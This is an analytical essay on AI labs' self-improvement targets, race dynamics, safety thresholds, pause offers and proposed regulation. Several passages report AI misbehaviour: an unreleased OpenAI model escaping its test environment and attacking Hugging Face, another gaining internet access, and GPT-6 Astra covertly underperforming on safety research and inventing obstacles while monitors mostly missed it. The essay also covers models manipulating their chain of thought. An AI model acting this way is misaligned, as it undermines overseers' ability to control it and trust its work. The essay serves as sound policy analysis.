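The predicted spending also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars while trading the lead. If the winner got 60 out of 100 and the loser 40, winning would be worth only 20 more than losing, and two equal labs would spend 5 each. A company that says nobody will be able to catch up once research is automated therefore gives rivals who believe it a reason to spend more.

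### Is it safer to know how rivals are doing?

A lab may respond to a rival by cutting corners on safety as well as spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this response. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's "enmity" is how much it minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

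Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability varies widely (µ = 2), enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability varies little (µ = 0.5), enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which is rarer when capability varies widely. In the bottom row all teams are fairly weak, so the risk is 78% when each team knows only its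 own capability and 67% when capabilities are public.

Real labs can't choose complete ignorance, since they know how their own models perform and can test rivals' models as soon as they are released. In practice, they are deciding whether to publish more, which is the choice between the last two columns.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) is more favourable to openness. In its model, the best team usually wins, but not always. A team that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, but 98% if *m* is 20. When teams publish their capabilities, rivals who find they are far apart take more care over safety, while rivals who find they are close cut back on it. Unless a lead is highly decisive, the first effect is larger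 and publication makes a disaster less likely.

The paper models countries racing for a military technology, so its result applies only loosely to companies. Its example is the atomic bomb. Einstein encouraged the American programme, but later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Leads in AI development have not looked very decisive so far. Google's Gemini briefly overtook its rivals in November 2025, then fell behind again. Recursive self-improvement could change that, because a lab with slightly better research agents might use them to extend its lead. If so, publishing progress would reduce the danger now but might increase it later, when outsiders would most want the information.

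Rivals learn much less about capability from a target date than from measurements. OpenAI's success rates and METR's study of Anthropic are closer to what counts as information in these models. An exaggerated declaration could be worse than silence, since it might convince a safe leader that a rival was about to catch up.

People seem to respond to what a competitor does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or their prediction that people's attitudes to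 risk would predict their choices.

In further analysis, when a player had just played safe and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title implies, because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players were not running companies, so the experiment is at most a hint about how executives behave.

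Labs also need to know whether their rivals have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn more by advancing a technology, but each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 10% while its rival stood still. The firm wants to continue if the yearly risk of disaster is 4%, and to stop if it is 12%. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the yearly risk equals the yearly percentage gain in profits, because each knows that the other will follow if it stops.

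If that news travels slowly, both firms may race until there is a disaster. Faster news doesn't always help, because when the firms only partly trust each other, quick detection can lead each to wait to stop until the other definitely has. A declared date could damage that trust by suggesting that the company means to carry on until it succeeds, whereas OpenAI's statement that it might delay for safety reasons could help preserve it.

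### Google responds to Anthropic's products

If OpenAI's target dates changed a competitor's plans, accounts of that competitor's decisions might mention them. The best-documented reaction by a large rival in the following year was Google's push to improve its coding agents, and the reports attribute that push to Anthropic's products.

People at Google DeepMind were increasingly convinced that Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, which draws on The Information. Anthropic said it used AI for almost all its code, while Google's chief financial officer put Google's figure at around 50%. Google formed a special team to close the gap. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quoted a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff they had to close it "to win the final sprint".

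Brin's end goal was AI that can improve itself, not just a better product for programmers. The team concentrated on making Gemini work well with Google's own code. Google couldn't release a model trained on that private code, but its researchers could use one to build better models for release. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported on April 21 that Google was also combining separate coding projects.

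Bigger changes followed in the summer. According to *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, Google delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because it was still behind in areas such as coding. On August 5, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chair, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. The next day, staff learned that some teams would move from DeepMind to other parts of Google. Seven people who knew about Gemini's development linked the reorganisation to the effort to regain the lead.

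Google was also considering buying expertise. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) cites a report that Google was in talks with Mechanize, which trains AI agents to write software. The price would have been more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee.

These accounts document Google responding to a competitor, Anthropic, and nothing in them suggests that OpenAI's target dates played a part. Google could compare Anthropic's tools with its own, and Brin addressed hundreds of staff in April, just as Anthropic was showing a preview of Claude Mythos. Google formed the strike team about six months after OpenAI's livestream.

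Google also did the opposite of what the simple contest model predicts for a lab that discovers it is behind. It may have thought the gap was easy to close, or the prize had grown. Brin's phrase about a final sprint suggests he thought the prize was close. The declarations could have contributed to that belief, but so could Google's own earlier work on AI that improves AI.

### Matching each other's words

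Rivals respond quickly to declarations with their own. Anthropic's June 2026 post on AI building itself made "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) a fashionable term almost immediately. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how other companies took advantage of this. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab.

This is the clearest case of a declaration prompting others, but the effect is superficial. A new label doesn't show that a company moved any people or computing power. The underlying facts also predate the declaration. In April, two months before Anthropic published its figure of 80%, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI was writing or co-writing a similar share of OpenAI's code. The two companies had similar numbers because both had good coding models.

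Google DeepMind has since adopted the term "recursive self-improvement". In January 2026, Hassabis said it was still unclear whether AI could complete the self-improvement loop without people. In November, Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new chief, credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up the company's progress and releases, according to a Financial Times report cited in Faridi (2026), *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. The two statements don't conflict if the term only means that AI helps to improve later versions of itself, as it does in Faridi's article. AlphaEvolve already did that for Gemini in 2025. Google may well have made real progress, but part of the change is that Kavukcuoglu uses a looser definition than Anthropic's.

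Investors can also pass the pressure on, as the Barclays analyst did in April by asking whether Meta would pursue self-improvement like other labs. The rivals' statements evidently affected what Meta had to explain to its shareholders. Zuckerberg had raised self-improvement with investors three months before OpenAI announced its dates, so Meta did not get the idea from those statements.

### New companies and the people who leave to found them

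Several new companies have raised money for AI that improves AI, or for something close to it.

| Start-up | Funding announced | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence | January 2026 | $300 million | AI that designs chips for better AI |
| Recursive Superintelligence | May 2026 | $650 million | AI that improves its own code |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | Selling self-improving AI research |
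| Noeri | November 2026 | $110 million | Self-improving AI systems for other companies |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering |

Together they raised about $2.5 billion, roughly Meta's weekly capital spending in the second quarter of 2026. That is not enough to compete with the largest labs at training frontier models, but it is a lot for companies this young. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) noted that Recursive Superintelligence had fewer than 30 employees and had not released a product. Its valuation of $4.65 billion came to more than $150 million per employee.

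Some of the money came from companies that could gain no matter who won. According to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026), GV, the venture fund of Google's parent Alphabet, led that round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. Nvidia's venture arm also backed Ricursive, according to the start-up's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026). Alphabet can therefore respond to a potential rival by buying a share of it, an option the contest model leaves out.

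It is hard to show that the big labs' declarations caused this investment. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* gives the fund's reasoning in one sentence: "AI is code, and now AI can code." That argument is about what models can already do, and an investor could have made it without hearing of OpenAI's dates. Ricursive's launch within about five weeks of the livestream is probably a coincidence, because its founders had spent years on AI for chip design. The declarations may still have helped the later companies raise money, since several of the industry's best-informed companies were by then saying that self-improvement was possible and important.

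The label has also spread to more ordinary products. Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, describes a company whose systems improve over time for the businesses that use them. This could be useful, but it is far from AI that designs its own successor.

The new companies also give some evidence about recruitment. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left in August to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports thousands of applications within 24 hours of the launch, and more than 400 in-person interviews before the company had an office. By December it had 43 people. The ambitious goal evidently didn't put candidates off, but many of them would probably have applied to work with Dean whatever the company did. Meta's hiring in 2025 is no easier to interpret, since the mission wasn't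 the only thing that attracted researchers to its superintelligence lab.

Declarations may also encourage a company's own people to leave. Dina (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that Mirendil's two founders had spent barely a year at Anthropic. Recursive Superintelligence's founders included former leaders from Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When Google reorganised in August, the two original technical leads of Gemini left to start a company. A lab that convinces its researchers that self-improving AI is close and immensely valuable gives them a reason to want a larger share of that value than a salary provides, and investors who believe the same thing can fund their attempts. In the contest model, adding a sixth equal lab would raise total spending from 80 to about 83 even if nobody thought the prize had grown.

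## When the target is also a safety threshold

OpenAI intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but in its safety rules it treats fully automated AI research as a danger serious enough to halt development. The target date is therefore also a rough estimate of when OpenAI will have to apply one of its strictest rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met one of its own.

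### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company manages AI abilities that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. A model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research.

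OpenAI accepts either of two signs that a model has reached its Critical threshold. The first is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is that models improve by a whole generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. In OpenAI's example, an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 would take four weeks instead of about twenty.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The 2025 version also had a lower threshold, at which AI could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. A model that reached it needed stronger protection against theft, and Anthropic had to argue in writing that the risk from any misaligned goals was acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a promise to hold models back unless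 it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company now relies more on publishing reports about the risks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development, for example by doubling its pace, and a higher level for AI that can replace, at a similar cost, "any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities. Google calls for tighter security at both levels. Before using such a model widely inside the company, it also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are manageable.

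| Company | Lower level | Higher level | Response at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Fully automated research, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Automates an entry-level researcher's job (2025 version) | AI doubles the pace of progress | Mainly a published account of the risks |
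| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates progress, for example doubling it | Automates any AI research team | Tighter security and a safety case |

OpenAI's threshold triggers the harshest response but is also the furthest from being reached. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which fits Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration. At double speed, OpenAI's step from o1 to o3 would still take ten weeks, and it would have to take four to count as Critical.

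The warning from OpenAI's measure of speed would also come late. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure that progress was running at five times the 2024 pace, its models would by then have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. An earlier warning would have to come from the other sign, the superhuman research agent, but OpenAI has not defined "superhuman". AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, such as speeding up training code, so it is unclear which agents would qualify.

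### Would the intern or the researcher count?

When OpenAI announced its research intern in September, it did not say whether the system had reached High for self-improvement, but it may well have. Agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent-workday were worth a third of a mid-career engineer's day, the average researcher would already have had the equivalent of one such assistant. By October the figure was 5.7, so less than a fifth of an engineer's day would be enough. Heavy users probably account for much of the total, though, so "every OpenAI researcher" may be the harder part of the definition to meet.

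The answer makes little difference, because the only specific requirement at High is a set of security controls. OpenAI requires the same controls for models rated High in cybersecurity, a level its models had reached before September.

Pachocki originally promised a "fully automated AI researcher", which is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI has since described a system that works under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the target without reaching Critical. A system could also match a human researcher without being superhuman.

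But a researcher that met Pachocki's original description would probably not stay below Critical for long. If one lab's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, progress could plausibly reach five times the 2024 pace within months, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments prevented it. Such a researcher should therefore be treated as a Critical system from the start. OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise the supervisor instead.

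### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI has already faced a possible Critical rating in cybersecurity, where the framework has the same instruction to halt. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

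OpenAI kept working on Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. It moved the work into more secure environments and began releasing the model about four weeks later, Kahn reported. OpenAI could reply that it had suitable safeguards in place by then, which the framework allows. Still, if it treats self-improvement the same way, a Critical rating in 2028 might lead to a few weeks of tighter security and then a release.

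The rule may also have changed by 2028. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had good reason to, since the 2025 version required it to halt at Critical without describing the safeguards that would let it resume. But a company rewriting a limit it is approaching can also loosen it. The 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

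No one outside OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, and for deliberately underperforming in tests, but not for self-improvement. This omission is strange because self-improvement is the only risk category that OpenAI has also made a company goal.

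### Can the automated researcher do the safety work?

OpenAI's main safety argument for the target is that alignment is also a research problem. In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company could run as many copies on safety as it could afford, so safety work might grow along with capabilities. More capable systems could also secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Pachocki considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

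The plan could work if AI became good enough to solve alignment before it became too dangerous to use, and if people could check its solutions. So it isn't quite circular, though Kahn called it that because the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is uncertain which will come first, and OpenAI admits that it cannot assume safety will keep pace and does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

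Checking models' work is also becoming harder. Companies monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. According to Kahn, Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less useful because advanced models can manipulate what they write and sometimes complete long tasks without writing any reasoning. If a model did alignment research to solve this problem, its own work would be hard to trust for the same reason.

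In November, OpenAI published direct evidence of this difficulty in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 16% of graded items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing. It did not tell anyone that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

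Because the tasks matched, a lack of skill cannot easily explain the difference. If the same pattern held across a lab's research, an hour of agent time would achieve almost 40% less when used for safety. The lab could in theory compensate by using 1.6 times as much agent time, but only if it knew about the problem, and extra attempts wouldn't help much if the model kept avoiding the same tasks.

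The result may be less worrying than it seems. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some safety research looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve them. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the behaviour is not inevitable. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also uses to make its models more capable, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Until it does, it can't take an automated researcher's safety work at face value.

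### Offers to slow down

If safety research may not keep up with capabilities, companies could slow capabilities development. They are reluctant to do this alone, so their public offers to slow down are partly addressed to rivals.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition is demanding because several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

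Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The chips and data centres have many legitimate uses, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Arms control treaties have overcome comparable problems, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build. The offer commits Anthropic to very little for now because nobody can meet its condition. It could still affect rivals' plans if they have assumed Anthropic would never stop. Anthropic also promised to research the systems that verification would need.

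OpenAI's figures for August show how hard verification could be. In the week after it restricted work on Astra, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, increasing the amount used for those models by 17.2% and offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. An inspector who could see how busy the chips were, but not what they were training, would hardly have noticed the restriction.

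OpenAI has also paused some of its work unilaterally. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Both pauses were sacrifices, but they lasted less than four weeks in total and followed embarrassing security failures. They show rivals that OpenAI will stop when its own systems break out, but not that it will stop because a model has become too good at research.

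On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made the more general proposal that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

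Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

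(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, so under an agreed limit, no lab could go below a set perplexity without showing its safeguards.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that improves smoothly during training, and a lab can calculate it without designing a new test. But *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pachocki, who suggested the measure, finds it hard to compare between labs and accepts that it misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

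Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures for the same measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing research projects without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could build an automated researcher while staying within its perplexity limit.

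The exchange is still more useful than another pair of general statements. Within two weeks, two rivals had published figures for the same measure and begun arguing about its merits, though neither had agreed to a limit.

### Making an offer credible while keeping the date

A rival that hears OpenAI offer to slow down also knows that OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The offer and the target are compatible if the date is conditional on safety, as OpenAI says. But the date is exact and the conditions are vague, so everyone will be able to see if OpenAI misses the date, but nobody will be able to show that it went ahead without meeting a particular safety requirement.

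OpenAI could fix this by publishing the conditions now. For instance, it could promise not to use an automated researcher to improve its next models until monitors caught nearly all deliberate underperformance in tests and outside examiners agreed that the model did equally good work on safety and capabilities. If OpenAI had not met them by March 2028, the target would lapse without a new announcement. Rivals could then plan around the conditions as well as the date.

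OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, an aspiration. OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Someone still has to give the order, but the system makes a promise to stop more practical.

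A company can also gain credibility by giving something up first. On November 30, the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. No security incident prompted the delay, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and improve its alignment, according to the same article. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

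Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a stronger signal than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic was not reacting to a breakout. But it is an imperfect signal, because rivals can't see when Anthropic would otherwise have started, and better alignment also makes a better product.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that such choices can spread through recruiting. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. That may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice, but a company that loses a recruit because it refused to delay its best model would have to weigh that against losing the lead.

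In the same essay, he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wants to slow it down instead. This is in tension with Anthropic's June statement that the option to pause would be good for the world. Rivals could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's conditional offer is now a firmer commitment to slow down than to pause.

### Speed limits, bans and compulsory reports

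Amodei wants Congress to limit by law how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it for research on more capable successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Parekh reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law.

The wait adds to what Ord calls the generation time, the time one pass through the self-improvement loop takes, so it matters more as the loop gets faster. The table uses the twenty weeks implied by OpenAI's example from 2024 and the four weeks that would count as Critical.

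| Generation time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks (140 days) | 154 days | 200 days | 230 days |
| 4 weeks (28 days) | 42 days | 88 days | 118 days |

A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, however capable the models became. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which is hardly a limit. The table exaggerates the delay, though, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The rule would also need to define capabilities research, since a company could otherwise use the new model immediately on projects labeled as safety work that also made models more capable.

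Other politicians want to forbid the goal altogether. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, but if it did, Meta would have to abandon its stated goal. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

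The effect of the narrower ban depends on how Congress defines the term. Anthropic's strict definition covers only fully autonomous development, so OpenAI could still build its researcher if people kept supervising it. Under Ord's loose definition, engineers could not use current coding agents to build new models.

A law could also require companies to report their progress, as OpenAI has asked. Pachocki also wants companies' safety frameworks to become compulsory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. A reporting law would be less drastic than a ban but easier to write. If it set the measures of progress in advance, companies could no longer choose the ones that make them look best. It would also give governments warning before a company reached its threshold.

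California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can still amend their frameworks, so the law requires them to keep to a threshold only until they change or remove it.

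Federal law has lagged behind. Republicans in Congress have mostly followed President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The White House could still oppose them. The administration has moved closer to Anthropic on outside evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports placing them inside AI companies, as Anthropic has started to do.

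### Do the warnings serve the leaders?

A leading company can gain from a slowdown. If everyone stops at once, it keeps its lead and can blame the rules when it misses a target date. It may also welcome a pause when it is short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

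How a rule affects competition depends on its design. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leader and lets followers catch up, so Amodei's speed limit would slow Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Altman and Brockman's limits would likewise bind the most capable lab first. Requiring expensive paperwork from every developer would instead favor large companies, which can afford it more easily.

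Self-interest better explains what the companies leave out. OpenAI warns that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but argues that it needs smarter models to make AI safe. Anthropic would accept a slowdown but calls a halt undesirable. Both have asked for limits that would let them keep building the system they warn about. They may be right that this is the safest course, but legislators have good reason to consult people who aren't building such a system about whether it is.
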